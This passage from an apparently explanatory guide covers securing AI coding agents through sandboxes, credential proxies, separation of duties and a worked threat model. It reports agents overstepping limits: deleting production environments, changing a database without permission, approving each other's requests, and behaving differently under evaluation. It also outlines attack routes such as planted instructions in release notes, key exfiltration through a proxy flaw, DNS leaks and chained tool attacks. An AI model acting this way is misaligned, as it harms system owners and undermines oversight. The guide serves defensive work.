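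| Limit | Route it closes | Route it leaves open | Work it prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| File and process isolation | Damage to files and programs outside the project | Anything a token permits on remote systems | Tasks that need other folders or local services |
| Limits on outgoing traffic | Sending data to unapproved addresses | Deletions and leaks through an approved address | Reading new websites, installing from new sources |
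| Secrets held outside the agent's environment | Copying a key to use it elsewhere | Misuse of the key while the agent runs | Use of tools that must read the key itself |
| Short-lived credentials for one task | Use of old or unrelated access | Harm within the task's scope and time | Long jobs and unplanned steps |
| Separate production account | Damage to production from development work | Damage by agents that need production access | Debugging directly on live data |
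| Backups the agent can't delete | Permanent loss of the copied data | Leaks, and loss of changes since the last copy | Quick removal of old copies |

### Isolating files and processes

An operating-system sandbox is a set of rules that the kernel (the core of the operating system) enforces on a program, such as a ban on writing outside the project folder. A container gives the program its own view of files and processes but shares the host's kernel. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so code trying to escape must also get past the software that separates the virtual machine from the host.

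Containers share the host's kernel, so a kernel flaw can let an attacker escape. In August, The Hacker News (2026) reported that Tencent researchers had used an 18-year-old flaw in Linux's networking code to break out of a container and reach the host. In a virtual machine, the same flaw would normally give an attacker control of only the virtual machine's own kernel.

Virtual machines have flaws too. Docker Sandboxes runs coding agents in small virtual machines. In September, according to The Hacker News, Docker warned that malicious code inside one on macOS could read or change files on the host outside the shared project folder, with the rights of the account running the virtual machine.

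By default, an agent in Docker Sandboxes edits the developer's live project through a shared folder, so it can cause harm outside the sandbox even when the isolation works. @IT's *人が「承認」した無害なコマンドでAIが乗っ取られる コードエディタCursorを襲った“2行の攻撃* explains that the files it can edit include Makefiles and Git hooks, which are scripts that Git runs automatically, for instance at each commit. A harmful command planted there runs with the developer's access the next time they build or commit outside the sandbox, and the usual list of changes doesn't show altered hooks. Docker offers an option that gives the agent its own copy of the project.

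*Aegis OS* (Zhao, 2026) describes a system built around a copy of the project. The agent can edit and test freely in the copy, save and restore snapshots, and needs approval only to merge its changes into the real project. The system gives hooks, Makefiles and pipeline files extra protection during the merge. Copying a project of 1,000 files took 6.3 milliseconds on a Mac, a negligible delay.

In logs of 52 real sessions with 28,087 tool calls, asking the user about individual actions would have interrupted 53.31% of calls (about 15,000), compared with 1.12% (about 315) under Aegis OS. Zhao's tests don't establish whether people review one large set of changes more carefully than many small ones.

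Zhao also ran 80 attacks. All of them succeeded without Aegis OS, and none succeeded with it. Switching off any one component let the attacks it was meant to stop succeed again. But Zhao built the system and chose the attacks, so the result is better evidence that each component works as intended than that the system would resist unanticipated attacks. The protection also depends on the agent sending every command and file change through Aegis OS. An agent that keeps its ordinary command-line tool can bypass it.

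### Limiting outgoing traffic

A network limit usually lets the agent contact only addresses on an approved list. This can stop it from sending files to a stranger's server, but not from deleting data at an approved address. If the agent manages a cloud account, the list has to include that cloud's API.

Finer rules help in some cases. Zhao's system adds a secret to a request only if the request type and URL path match what the operator allowed for that secret, so an operator could permit reading and refuse deletion. This works well for an API with a separate URL for each operation. If an API receives every operation at one URL and the details are in the request body, the filter must also interpret the body.

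Checks against a list can also miss some kinds of traffic. OSV's *CVE-2026-12039* (2026) records that Docker Sandboxes checked web traffic against its list but not lookups in the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names into network addresses. Code in the sandbox could put data in the names it looked up, and an attacker running the DNS server for those names could read the data.

An agent can sometimes get out of its sandbox through a service the sandbox is allowed to contact. In the Hugging Face incident, according to GitLab (2026), an agent reached the internet through a flaw in a package proxy, an approved service for fetching software. CI/CD machines that run code behind a list of approved addresses are set up the same way.

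### Holding secrets outside the agent's environment

Many agents need a key to do their work, but they don't need to see it. Docker's *Manage credentials* describes how a proxy can supply the key from outside:

1. The developer stores the real key on the host, normally in the operating system's password store.
2. The sandbox receives a placeholder in its place.
3. The agent sends a request that contains the placeholder.
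4. The proxy, which runs on the host, checks whether the request matches a service with a stored key. If it does, the proxy puts in the real key and forwards the request.

An agent can't leak a key it never receives, even if it follows planted instructions to do so, but it can still use the key indirectly. Docker handles SSH keys similarly. Programs in the sandbox can have the host sign a login, but they can't read or copy the private key. A hijacked agent could therefore push hostile code while the session lasts, but the attacker couldn't take the key and use it later.

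Some work doesn't fit this arrangement, so Docker lets whoever supplies an agent's configuration turn off the masking for a sign-in token, which sends the real token into the sandbox. Other features can bypass the proxy by accident. Until July 2026, for example, connecting to a sandbox over SSH passed keys from the developer's environment into it by default, according to Docker's release notes (2026).

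NVIDIA's *Which sandbox runtime prevents AI agents from stealing API keys* (2026) describes a similar proxy in its OpenShell product and claims that it eliminates the threat of key theft. This overstates what any such proxy can do, because the proxy holds or fetches the real key and can send it to the wrong place.

### The Docker Sandboxes flaw

Docker's proxy could do exactly that until the company released a fix on 30 November 2026. Peyton Kennedy, a researcher at the security company Endor Labs, found the flaw, which has the identifier CVE-2026-136998. IT之家's *请升级：Docker 沙箱曝泄密漏洞，影响 OpenAI、GitHub 等 AI 服务* explains the cause:

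1. A developer installs a third-party kit, which is a package that sets up an agent for the sandbox, and approves the addresses that may receive a key.
2. An update to the kit replaces an approved address with the attacker's.
3. On the next run, Docker checks that the developer approved the service, such as Anthropic, but doesn't check the address.
4. The proxy adds the real key to a request and sends it to the attacker, without asking the developer.

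According to Docker's documentation, a kit needs new approval when it requests addresses that the earlier approval doesn't cover. The software failed to enforce this rule on later runs. Version 0.55.0 fixes this by sending API keys and sign-in tokens only to the addresses approved for each, and it treats an approval without an address as missing.

A stronger virtual machine would have made no difference, because the key never entered it and no code had to escape. Isolation controls where code runs, so protecting credentials requires separate limits on who receives a key and what the key permits. The macOS flaw in September was an isolation failure in the same product, and fixing it didn't fix the proxy.

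The faulty code served 13 services, including OpenAI, Anthropic and GitHub. PCQuest reports that the demonstration used a test key and that the findings do not confirm widespread exploitation.

AWS had a related problem in AgentCore, a service that runs agents' code in isolated virtual machines. Infosecurity Magazine's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials* reports that the security company BeyondTrust used a crafted package name to run commands inside one. The isolation held, but the commands could read temporary credentials for the AWS role attached to the virtual machine. BeyondTrust found a way around AWS's first fix, and AWS then released a second. BeyondTrust advises customers to attach no role if the code doesn't need AWS, and a role with narrow permissions if it does, which would also limit the harm from similar flaws in the future.

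### Narrowing credentials in scope and time

A narrow credential permits only the operations and resources one task needs, and a short-lived one expires soon after. For an agent that serves many employees, Goel recommends an "on-behalf-of" token, which carries the rights of the employee who made the request. This prevents a junior employee from using the agent to read code they couldn't open directly.

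Limiting a credential's scope and limiting its lifetime protect against different attackers. Help Net Security's *Bots exploited leaked AWS key from Docker image in under 8 seconds* (2026) reports that two researchers at Stony Brook University hid decoy AWS, OpenAI and Anthropic keys in 300 Docker images and published the images without advertising them. In the first 100 images, someone used the AWS key after a median of 51 seconds, and always within 15 minutes. A token that expired after an hour would still have been valid at first use in all 100 cases.

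Misuse of the OpenAI keys developed more slowly. After short bursts of use, the keys lay idle for weeks, and then someone emptied an account in under 24 hours. A token valid for one hour would have expired long before that. In a second round, some of the OpenAI and Anthropic keys had restricted permissions, and nobody ran a model with those keys.

These keys were in public registries that bots search constantly, so a key that an agent leaks somewhere less visible may go unused for longer. Many of the first calls also only tested whether a key worked. Still, the results are a good reason to limit what a key can do even if it expires quickly.

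The program that issues credentials has to be outside the agent's control, or the agent can request broader ones. Goel notes that narrow tokens require extra infrastructure and can complicate work. A repair that turns out to need access to a second service will stop until someone grants it.

### Separating production from development

Developers often need real credentials to test their software, so removing every secret isn't practical. Formal's *Sandboxing agentic coding tools is a networking problem* therefore recommends separate credentials for development, staging and production. If production also has its own cloud account, development credentials give no access to its resources. The cloud provider then refuses the request if an agent names a production database by mistake.

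The protection fails if a development machine holds any credential that leads to production, as at PocketOS. It also does little when an agent's job is to repair production. Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* describes an agent that deleted a production environment, and says that giving an agent its own narrowly scoped identity "prevents this whole category of failure". That is true only if the scope excludes deletion, because an agent with permission to replace a faulty environment may still replace the wrong one.

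Separation also makes some faults harder to find, because some bugs appear with live data but not in a small test database. Teams can copy production data into the test account, but then they have to protect or remove the customer details in the copy.

### Separating proposals from execution

Under separation of duties, the party that proposes a change doesn't approve or execute it. For example, an agent can open a pull request, a person can review it, and a pipeline can deploy the change with credentials that the agent doesn't hold. The separation fails if the agent can also approve the pull request or rewrite the pipeline's script.

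*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) applies separation of duties to individual actions. The agent drafts an action, a program with fixed rules approves or refuses it, a second program executes approved actions, and an auditor reviews the records. The agent can give the operation and the full file path in separate fields, so the approving program doesn't have to interpret a shell command. Each approval is valid once and only for the exact contents of the file that will run.

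Those last two details address flaws found in tests of earlier versions. In one, an agent could get a script approved, change its contents and then run it. Another blocked only 77.8% of attempts to reuse an old approval, and single-use approvals raised this to 100%.

Jing tested the design on 313 cases, assuming the agent was hostile or under an attacker's control. Attacks succeeded 98.3% of the time when the agent's actions ran directly, 30.8% with the approval system but no sandbox, and 7.7% with both. The sandbox therefore stopped three quarters of the attacks that got past the approval system.

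The full system also refused six of the 54 legitimate operations in the test (11.1%). With so few operations, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 22%. The main sandbox results come from a simulated sandbox. When Jing ran 66 attacks against the real one, 7.6% succeeded, which is almost the same overall rate as in the simulation. But many individual cases came out differently, so the close match may be partly luck.

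Telling a model to require approval worked far worse. Jing gave that instruction to three models and asked them to judge 150 cases five times each. The models permitted 78.1% of the dangerous operations. One model treated "please execute this" as authorisation and permitted every dangerous operation.

Review can also fail when another agent replaces the human reviewer. Jing cites an industry analysis that agents can approve their own requests by routing them through one another, but his own tests did not cover cooperation between agents. The risk is realistic, since one agent in the Hugging Face incident accepted another's "GO" as permission.

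Zhao's 0% and Jing's 7.7% can't be used to rank the two systems because the studies cover different attacks. Jing's agent may forge or reuse approvals, which Zhao's attacks do not focus on. Zhao's tests include poisoned build files, while Jing excludes supply-chain attacks. Goel's experiment assumes an agent that means no harm. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026), a November survey of 142 studies on the security of AI-assisted development, including how agents execute code, finds the same problem throughout the field, with "limited consensus on terminology, threat assumptions, and evaluation". A low attack success rate in one of these studies may therefore mean only that the study left out the attack a particular team should worry about.

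### Identifying the agent in logs

An agent's actions are easier to trace when it has its own account, and the owner can revoke its access without locking out the developer. This doesn't prevent the first harmful action, but it can help someone stop the next one sooner.

The log also has to record the right facts. IT之家 reports that, with the Docker Sandboxes flaw, the log showed an ordinary allowed connection but not that the proxy had added a key. Recording which credential went to which address would have exposed this. BeyondTrust likewise warns that an attacker using AgentCore's role could look like a legitimate application in AWS logs. In both cases, the logged identity could be correct and still mislead an investigator.

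Logs can also lose records without tampering. Jing's log lost 9.66% of records when two processes wrote to it at once and 31.32% when eight did. A company that runs many agents should test its log with simultaneous writers before relying on it.

### Staged release, rollback and protected backups

In a staged release, the team first deploys a change to a small share of servers or users and extends it only if nothing goes wrong. If the team notices a fault while only 1% of users have the new version, the other 99% don't get it. Staging doesn't help much with a change to a database that every server shares, or with a vulnerability that causes no visible trouble for months.

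Rollback, which returns a system to an earlier state, works best for code and configuration, where the earlier version still exists. Zhao's system can restore an agent's copy of a project in milliseconds, but this doesn't undo changes the agent has already made to a database or cloud account. Restoring a database from a backup also removes the orders and messages that customers added after the backup.

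A backup protects against an agent only if the agent can't delete it. In the earlier notation, where P* is the agent's effective authority, a backup B is safe from deletion by the agent if

delete(B) ∉ P*.

A team can keep backups out of an agent's reach by storing them in an account whose credentials the agent can't access. Some storage services can also lock a copy for a fixed period so that even an administrator can't delete it. Backups stored with the original data, as they were at PocketOS, can be lost in the same deletion.

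If the system makes a backup every k hours and keeps each one for R days, a deletion can destroy up to k hours of changes. The team can recover only if it notices the damage within R days, because after that every remaining backup may contain the damaged data. Locked backups also cost more to store, and a company that has to erase a customer's data may need to wait for the lock to expire.

### Operations that cannot be rolled back

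Replacing a leaked key stops its further use, but the attacker keeps whatever they copied before then. Even an owner who watched the decoy keys' download counter would have acted too late for most of the AWS keys, which were in use within a minute, because the counter ran about five to six minutes behind.

A sent email can't reliably be recalled, and people may act on it before a correction reaches them. Withdrawing a faulty package from a public registry doesn't remove it from the machines that installed it. A payment may be reversible, but often only if the recipient or the bank agrees.

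For operations like these, a team has to set limits before the agent acts. It can block the agent from performing the operation, require another party to perform it, or queue it for a few minutes so that someone can cancel it. A queue works for email and package releases, but not for a secret sent inside an ordinary web request. The only dependable protection in that case is to keep the agent from accessing the secret.

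## How to build a threat model for a deployment

Every barrier against a harmful agent takes money or time or reduces useful work, so an owner has to choose which routes to harm to block first. A threat model gives the owner a basis for that choice and takes ten steps to build.

This example illustrates the steps with an invented company and invented rates and losses. The company runs 40 services, and every night an agent checks each one for new versions of its dependencies, the outside packages the service is built on. The agent reads the release notes, changes the version numbers, runs the tests and fixes whatever the new versions broke. If the tests pass, it merges the change and the pipeline deploys it. The agent runs inside that pipeline, where a token gives full access to production.

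### Steps 1 to 3: scope, assets and authority

Step 1 is to set the scope by writing down which agent, model, settings and systems the analysis covers. Here it covers the nightly job, the 40 repositories, the pipeline and the production account. It leaves out the developers' laptops and flaws in the cloud provider's software, so someone has to deal with those separately.

The scope should also record how much the agent decides alone. Jha and colleagues distinguish six levels of autonomy, from 0 to 5. At level 3, a person approves individual commands or risky steps. At level 4, the person approves only the finished result, such as a pull request. At level 5, the person approves only exceptions and the policies that govern the agent. The levels describe how people use an agent, so one product can run at several of them. The dependency agent merges its own work, so it is close to level 5, even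 if the company's developers use the same product at level 3.

In step 2, the team lists the assets and the kind of harm that matters for each. An attacker could copy the customer database, and anyone with access could alter or delete it. For source code, the main concern is alteration, because hostile code would reach customers in the next release. The token needs its own entry because a thief could use it from anywhere. Backups and logs belong on the list too, since the company would need both after an incident.

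Step 3 is to draw the authority graph, which shows everything the agent can reach by following one credential to the next. The nightly job can write to all 40 repositories and read the production token. That token gives access to the databases, their backups and the deployment system. The job needs only a branch in each repository, the package registry and somewhere to run tests, so most of the access in the graph is unnecessary.

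The agent can also reach production without the token, by merging code that runs inside a service with that service's database password. Taking the token away from the nightly job would therefore not block access to production if the agent could still merge its own changes.

### Steps 4 and 5: trust boundaries and sources of harm

Step 4 is to mark the trust boundaries and write down what the company assumes at each. Jha and colleagues propose five boundaries, four of which apply directly to the example.

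| Boundary | In the example | What the company assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Person and agent | Standing instructions, with nobody present at night | The instructions still match what the company wants |
| Agent and model | Code and release notes go to the model's supplier, and tool calls come back | The supplier keeps the code private and provides the expected model |
| Agent and tools | The package manager and the test runner | Both do only what their documentation describes |
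| Local machine and cloud | Not present, because the job already runs in the cloud | – |
| Agent and outside software | New packages and their release notes | The publishers are genuine and mean no harm |

The fourth boundary separates a developer's machine from online services, but the most important boundary in the example is between the pipeline and production, which are both in the cloud. A team should therefore add a boundary wherever the level of trust changes, whether or not a published list includes it.

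Jha and colleagues also warn that data accepted at one boundary is often trusted at the next. In the example, the tests run the new package's code, so a malicious package could make a failing test appear to pass. The agent would then treat the result as proof that the update is safe and merge it.

In step 5, the team lists the sources of harm, with at least one concrete case for each:

- **Error.** While clearing up after a failed test, the agent mistakes production for a test environment and deletes a database.
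- **Outsider.** Release notes contain a planted instruction to publish the job's credentials.
- **Component supplier.** A new package version includes an installation script that steals the token.
- **Intruder.** A thief with a developer's account rewrites the agent's standing instructions. An employee who misuses legitimate access belongs here too.
- **The agent itself.** An update fails because the production database has an old structure, so the agent changes the database without permission.

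Jha and colleagues use a different set of five classes, one of which, "compromised agents", includes both manipulated agents and merely unreliable ones. Both kinds may issue the same command, but they need different remedies, so it is better to list them separately. For example, a filter for planted instructions won't stop an agent from mistaking one database for another.

An outsider can also do harm without instructing the agent. Jha and colleagues point out that a plausible but insecure code example can be enough. In the dependency example, a migration guide might recommend turning off certificate checks, and the agent could copy that setting into every service that uses the package.

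### How published threat models differ

A team that borrows a defence from a published study also adopts the study's assumptions, and four studies of agents make quite different ones. Goel's analysis of cloud agents and the approval system Caper assume that harm comes mainly from mistakes and hostile input. Aegis OS, which gives the agent a copy of the project to work on, treats the model as entirely untrusted. So does *Compositional Exploits in Autonomous Coding Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), which studies attacks that combine harmless tools.

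| Threat model | What it trusts | What may cause harm | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goel, cloud agents | The agent's intentions and code, and the systems beneath it | Errors, and hostile text or files that the agent reads | Software flaws, and attacks on hardware or on the model's training |
| Wu and colleagues, Caper | The approving model, the snapshots and the container | Errors, overreach, planted text, and scripts with hidden effects | Malicious users, and actions other than shell commands |
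| Shah and Kathrotia, combined tools | The developer, the supervising program, the Linux kernel and each tool's code | A model that an attacker steers into a harmful sequence | Tools that are malicious themselves |
| Zhao, Aegis OS | The operating system's kernel and Aegis OS | A model that errs or follows an attacker, and agents that overwrite each other's work | Actions that bypass Aegis OS |

Shah and Kathrotia illustrate their attack with two tools. The first checks configuration files and can read credentials but can't use the network. The second sends notifications over the network but isn't allowed to read credential files. If the agent has the first tool write its report to a temporary file and the second tool send that file, the credentials leave the company.

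Five scanners that inspect tools one at a time detected none of the tools in these attacks, because the threat model assumes that every tool is harmless. The result shows that scanning can't prevent harmful combinations. Packages still need a scan before the dependency agent installs them, because the company's main worry about packages is malicious code, which this threat model excludes. Shah and Kathrotia's own defence blocked nearly every attack in their tests, but those tests also excluded malicious code, so they don't show how well the defence handles it.

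Goel assumes that the underlying systems work as designed. Under that assumption, removing the production token from the nightly job would stop a malicious package from reaching the token. The Docker Sandboxes flaw broke the assumption, because the Docker Sandboxes proxy could send a key to an attacker even though the key never entered the sandbox. A company that wants protection against such flaws also has to limit what each key permits.

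Caper's weakest assumption for this purpose is that the approving model can be trusted. That model receives shortened versions of earlier tool outputs and a report on what the command did, so text written by an attacker can reach it. Wu and colleagues tell the model to treat everything it receives as evidence and ignore any instructions, but their threat model assumes that this works. Caper's check looks less sufficient for a company that expects attackers to write text for the approver as well as the agent.

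The dependency agent also needs the network, which Caper normally switches off. Wu and colleagues say that Caper could safely allow access to approved addresses such as package registries, because whatever they return stays in the container and disappears if the system restores the snapshot. But a request could still carry a secret out of the container, and restoring the snapshot wouldn't undo the leak.

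Of the four models, only Zhao's lists hazards between non-malicious agents. For example, agents working in parallel may overwrite each other's edits, which could happen if several nightly runs repaired the same shared library. To rely on Aegis OS, the company would have to run the package manager and every test inside it.

### What OWASP and government guidance add

Two public bodies of guidance help a team check that its list is complete. The first comes from OWASP (2025), an open community that publishes software security guidance. Its Top 10 for Agentic Applications appeared in December 2025, with input from more than 100 researchers, practitioners and companies. Giskard's *OWASP Top 10 for agentic applications 2026* (2025) gives the ten entries:

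1. agent goal hijack
2. tool misuse and exploitation
3. identity and privilege abuse
4. agentic supply chain vulnerabilities
5. unexpected code execution
6. memory and context poisoning
7. insecure communication between agents
8. cascading failures
9. exploitation of people's trust in agents
10. rogue agents

Several entries suggest risks the company might otherwise miss. If the agent keeps notes on how it repaired each package, a planted note could mislead it again on later nights, which is called memory poisoning. If the agent copies one faulty repair into all 40 services, the result is a cascading failure.

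The OWASP list fits the dependency agent poorly in two places. "Unexpected code execution" is hard to apply to an agent that runs new outside code every night as part of its job. The list also has no entry for acting on the wrong target, the most common cause of harm in reported incidents. The closest entry is tool misuse, which can result from ambiguous prompts, excess privilege or poisoned inputs, according to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*. A team that used only OWASP's headings could easily spend most of its time on attackers rather than on the agent's own mistakes.

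The second is government guidance. On 1 May 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and five partner agencies from the US, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK released joint advice on agents (CISA, 2026). The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) sorts the risks into five groups: privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure and accountability. Structural risks come from the connections between agents and tools, so a team can miss them if it examines each agent separately.

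One scenario in the guidance closely resembles the case of the dependency agent. A company gives an agent broad write access so it can install security patches. An insider asks it to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow this, even though the insider is not in the privileged IT group. The company in the example should therefore record both who can instruct its agent and what the agent can reach.

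The six agencies also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad access to critical systems. An agent with a production token does not meet this standard, and neither would most operations agents. The company could still follow the advice by limiting the agent to proposing updates.

For repetitive work, the guidance recommends considering methods less risky than an agent. A script could change the version numbers, run the tests, and start the agent only when a test failed. If one update in ten failed, the agent would run 1,460 times a year instead of 14,600. But errors would probably fall by less than 90%, because the failed updates are the ones where the agent has to improvise.

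Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance* reports that the agencies also want people to approve high-impact actions. This works for the company only if the reviews happen in the morning and reviewers have enough time. Reviewing 40 updates a day at five minutes each would take more than three hours.

### Step 6: tracing the routes

In step 6, the team traces each route from its source to the harm, one event at a time. For a malicious component, the route might be:

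1. An attacker publishes a malicious version of a package that one of the services uses.
2. The agent installs it to run the tests.
3. The installation script reads the production token.
4. The script sends the token to the attacker.
5. The attacker uses the token to copy the customer database.

The company could add a barrier at each event. It could delay installing new versions, keep the token out of the job, restrict outgoing traffic, or make the token work only from the company's network. A more cautious model would help little, because all the model does in this route is install a package, as its task requires.

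Tracing can also reveal routes with no attacker and no single dangerous step. Suppose the agent runs a test that fails and prints the job's credentials in its log. If the agent then files a bug report on the package's public issue tracker and attaches the log, it publishes the credentials, even though running a test and filing a bug report are both reasonable.

By comparing all the routes, the team can see where they meet. In the example, all five sources can reach production through the token in the nightly job, so a barrier there would affect more routes than a barrier anywhere else.

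### Step 7: estimating frequency and loss

In step 7, the team estimates how often each route leads to harm and what that harm would cost. Let n be the number of opportunities in a year, q the share of them that are dangerous, and p the chance that a dangerous one succeeds. If each success costs ℓ, then

expected events = n × q × p, and expected annual loss = n × q × p × ℓ.

The agent runs once a night on each of 40 services, or 14,600 times a year. If it makes one destructive error per 20,000 runs, the company can expect 14,600 ÷ 20,000 = 0.73 destructive errors a year.

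If the agent makes 14,600 runs a year and reads five outside documents in each, it reads 73,000 documents a year. Suppose that one document in 100,000 contains an attack and 1% of attacks succeed. The expected number of successful attacks is then 73,000 × 0.00001 × 0.01 = 0.0073 a year, or about one every 137 years. Errors would be 100 times as common as successful attacks.

This estimate assumes the agent encounters hostile documents by chance. If an attacker targets this company and makes 120 attempts a year, the same 1% success rate gives 1.2 expected successes a year. Injection would then be more common than error, even though the agent and the model are the same.

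The other routes also need estimates. Suppose the company installs 8,000 new package versions a year and one in 200,000 is malicious. Assume also that an intruder takes over the agent once in 50 years and that harmful overreach occurs once in 100,000 runs. A destructive error costs $20,000, overreach costs $10,000, and any theft of production data costs $500,000.

| Route | Expected events a year | Loss per event | Expected annual loss |
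|---|---|---|---|
| Destructive error | 0.73 | $20,000 | $14,600 |
| Goal overreach | 0.146 | $10,000 | $1,460 |
| Malicious component | 0.04 | $500,000 | $20,000 |
| Intruder | 0.02 | $500,000 | $10,000 |
| Injection met by chance | 0.0073 | $500,000 | $3,650 |
| Targeted injection, if it occurs | 1.2 | $500,000 | $600,000 |

Errors are the most frequent of the first five routes, but malicious components cost more. Targeted injection costs far more than either if it occurs. Three targeted attacks a year, at an expected loss of $5,000 each, would raise the expected annual loss from injection above that from errors.

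The $600,000 figure counts another $500,000 loss for every success, but a thief who copies the database twice gains little from the second copy. If the attempts are independent and only the first success counts, the chance of a loss is 1 − 0.99¹²⁰, or about 70%, and the expected loss is about $350,000. If the attacker instead repeats one attack that either always works or never does, the chance is 1% and the expected loss is $5,000. Targeted injection can therefore rank first or well below error with the same average success rate.

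The team's own records may not be enough to establish the error rate either. At 0.73 expected errors a year, the company has a 48% chance of seeing none in its first year. Even if all 14,600 runs that year are error-free, the true rate could still be as high as about one error in 4,900 runs, or three a year, at 95% confidence. To show that the rate is below one in 20,000, the company would need around 60,000 error-free runs, which would take just over four years.

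Published rates can serve as a check. Based on Tang and colleagues' logs, the rate appears to be about one hard-to-reverse case per 1,900 sessions, or nearly eight a year here. Developers in those sessions worked with an agent on varied tasks, so the rate may not apply to a nightly job. But the more than tenfold difference is a good reason to repeat the calculation with a higher error rate. Test results also need caution because, as the Australian Cyber Security Centre warns in its guidance, agents may change their behaviour during an evaluation.

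### How to weigh demonstrated attacks against reported errors

The public evidence for setting such rates seems contradictory. Wang and colleagues' catalogue includes 89 attacks that researchers demonstrated, of which 76 were prompt injection. It also includes 72 incidents that caused harm outside tests, but most of these had no attacker, and only two were prompt injection. A team might therefore put injection first if it reads research papers, but would probably put errors first if it reads incident reports.

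Neither number is a rate, because the number of demonstrations depends on what researchers choose to study, and a successful one proves only that an attack worked on a particular product at a particular time. Wang and colleagues rebuilt 12 published injection attacks, and five current models caused harm in 2 of 180 sessions. Some of the attacks failed because the rebuilt versions lacked details about the original products. In later rounds with eight of the attacks, five succeeded against the older GPT-4.1-mini and between zero and four against each current model. Published attacks evidently become much less effective as models improve, but some still work.

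Incident counts miss thefts that nobody discovers. The catalogue's figures are consistent with this. The demonstrated injections disclosed data in 44 of 76 cases, whereas real incidents involved data loss in 32 cases and disclosure in 10. If real injections resemble the demonstrated ones, many would disclose data, which is the harm that is easiest to miss.

Of the 72 real-world incidents, 62 had no attacker and 10 were attacks. If people were about six times as likely to report an accident as an attack, the two would be equally common in reality, and a reporting gap of that size is easy to believe. For prompt injection attacks alone to be as common as accidents, the gap would have to be 31-fold, which is possible but much harder to assume without evidence.

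A company with no particular reason to expect attackers should deal with the agent's errors first, because there is direct evidence that they cause serious harm in ordinary use, even when no attacker targets the company. But the team should not set the attack rate near zero in its threat model just because few victims have reported attacks.

The number of errors rises with the number of runs, while the number of targeted attacks depends on what an attacker could gain. Halving the runs would roughly halve the errors but might not reduce targeted attacks at all. It is therefore better to calculate the attack routes twice, once for a year in which nobody targets the company and once for a year in which somebody does. Barriers that help in both cases are the safest investment.

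A security team could justify any expense by imagining a determined attacker, so the team should have to explain what the attacker would gain and why this company would be an attractive source of it. A token that gives access to the data of 40 services is an attractive target. A token that can only open pull requests in a public project is less valuable, though an attacker might still want it as a way to reach the project's users.

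### Step 8: placing barriers

In step 8, the team adds barriers to the calculation one at a time. Suppose the company considers three:

- **Protected backups.** The company keeps backups in an account that the production token can't open. This cuts the cost of a destructive error or overreach to $4,000 but doesn't affect theft.
- **No production token in the nightly job.** The agent opens a pull request, a person merges it, and a separate pipeline deploys it. This leaves 10% of destructive errors, 25% of overreach, 20% of successful injections, and half of the harm from malicious components and intruders.
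- **A one-week wait.** The agent ignores package versions less than a week old. By then, others have exposed 80% of the malicious ones.

| Route | No barriers | Protected backups | Token removed as well | One-week wait as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destructive error | $14,600 | $2,920 | $292 | $292 |
| Goal overreach | $1,460 | $584 | $146 | $146 |
| Malicious component | $20,000 | $20,000 | $10,000 | $2,000 |
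| Intruder | $10,000 | $10,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Injection met by chance | $3,650 | $3,650 | $730 | $730 |
| **Total without targeting** | **$49,710** | **$37,154** | **$16,168** | **$8,168** |
| Targeted injection, if it occurs | $600,000 | $600,000 | $120,000 | $120,000 |

The ranking changes as the company adds barriers. Protected backups move destructive error from second to fourth among the first five routes, behind injection that the agent meets by chance. Malicious components stay first until the company introduces the one-week wait, after which intruders are the largest remaining cost. A company that kept using its first ranking would keep spending money on problems it had largely solved.

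The value of a barrier also depends on which others are already in place. Protected backups save $12,556 a year on their own but only $1,387 if the company has already removed the token. Removing the token first saves $32,155, so the company should start there if the two cost about the same. The backups would still be worth having because they also protect against mistakes by people and ordinary scripts, which the table leaves out.

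Multiplying the miss rates of several barriers assumes that they fail independently. If two barriers each miss 10% of attacks for unrelated reasons, together they miss 1%. If both depend on the same repository settings, an intruder who can change those settings defeats both. The team should write down what each barrier depends on and be suspicious of any low miss rate calculated by multiplying several others.

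The threat model should also include risks that barriers create. A one-week wait before installing new package versions delays fixes for known vulnerabilities, so the company needs an exception for urgent security updates. An attacker could exploit that exception by labeling a malicious version as urgent, so a person should confirm each exception against a source other than the package's own release notes.

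The average annual cost can also be low even when a single loss would be more than the company could survive. Here the expected cost is $8,168 a year, but one theft would cost $500,000. The company could reduce that maximum by replacing the one production token with 40, each limited to one service. If the losses were spread evenly across the services, the theft of one token would cost the company $12,500.

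Targeted injection still costs $120,000 a year with all three barriers. If the company has reason to expect such attacks, it could withhold release notes from the agent and show it only version numbers and test results. The agent would then be worse at repairing code that a new version breaks, because release notes often explain what changed.

### Steps 9 and 10: residual risk and new analysis

Step 9 is to record the risk that remains. Each entry should name the route, the estimated loss, the assumption behind the estimate, the person who accepts the risk and the date of the next review. For malicious components, the entry might read: "A malicious update may go unnoticed for more than a week and pass review. We expect to lose $2,000 a year this way, based on a guess that four in five malicious updates are discovered within a week. The head of engineering accepts this risk until the next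 review on 1 March."

The words "based on a guess" help keep colleagues from later treating the $2,000 as a measurement. Naming a person also helps, because someone who has to sign for a risk has a reason to question the estimate.

In step 10, the team decides in advance which changes require a new analysis. For the dependency agent, these would include:

- a new model, or a new version of the harness;
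- a new tool, add-on or credential, or wider permissions for an existing one;
- more services, or more frequent runs;
- a new source of outside text, such as customers' bug reports;
- fewer approvals, or permission for the agent to merge its own work again;
- another system that starts to rely on the agent's output;
- an incident, a near miss or a sign that someone is targeting the company.

A new model doesn't always require much work, because the team can rerun its existing tests. Wang and colleagues report that running all their replications on one model costs between $0.54 and $47. When they ran them on Claude Sonnet 5.5, it caused no harm in five replications where at least four earlier models had. But in 30 others, Anthropic's safety filter returned empty replies when the hazard was present, so those replications produced no usable result. A team that saw no harm in such a test could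 wrongly conclude that the new model had handled the hazard safely.

It is harder to notice when other systems start to rely on an agent, because the agent itself does not change. The joint government guidance describes a company that reviews a purchasing agent's permissions only at installation. Over time, other agents come to trust the purchasing agent's output. An attacker then takes over a minor tool that the purchasing agent uses, gains the agent's excessive access, and can change contracts and approve payments without setting off an alert.

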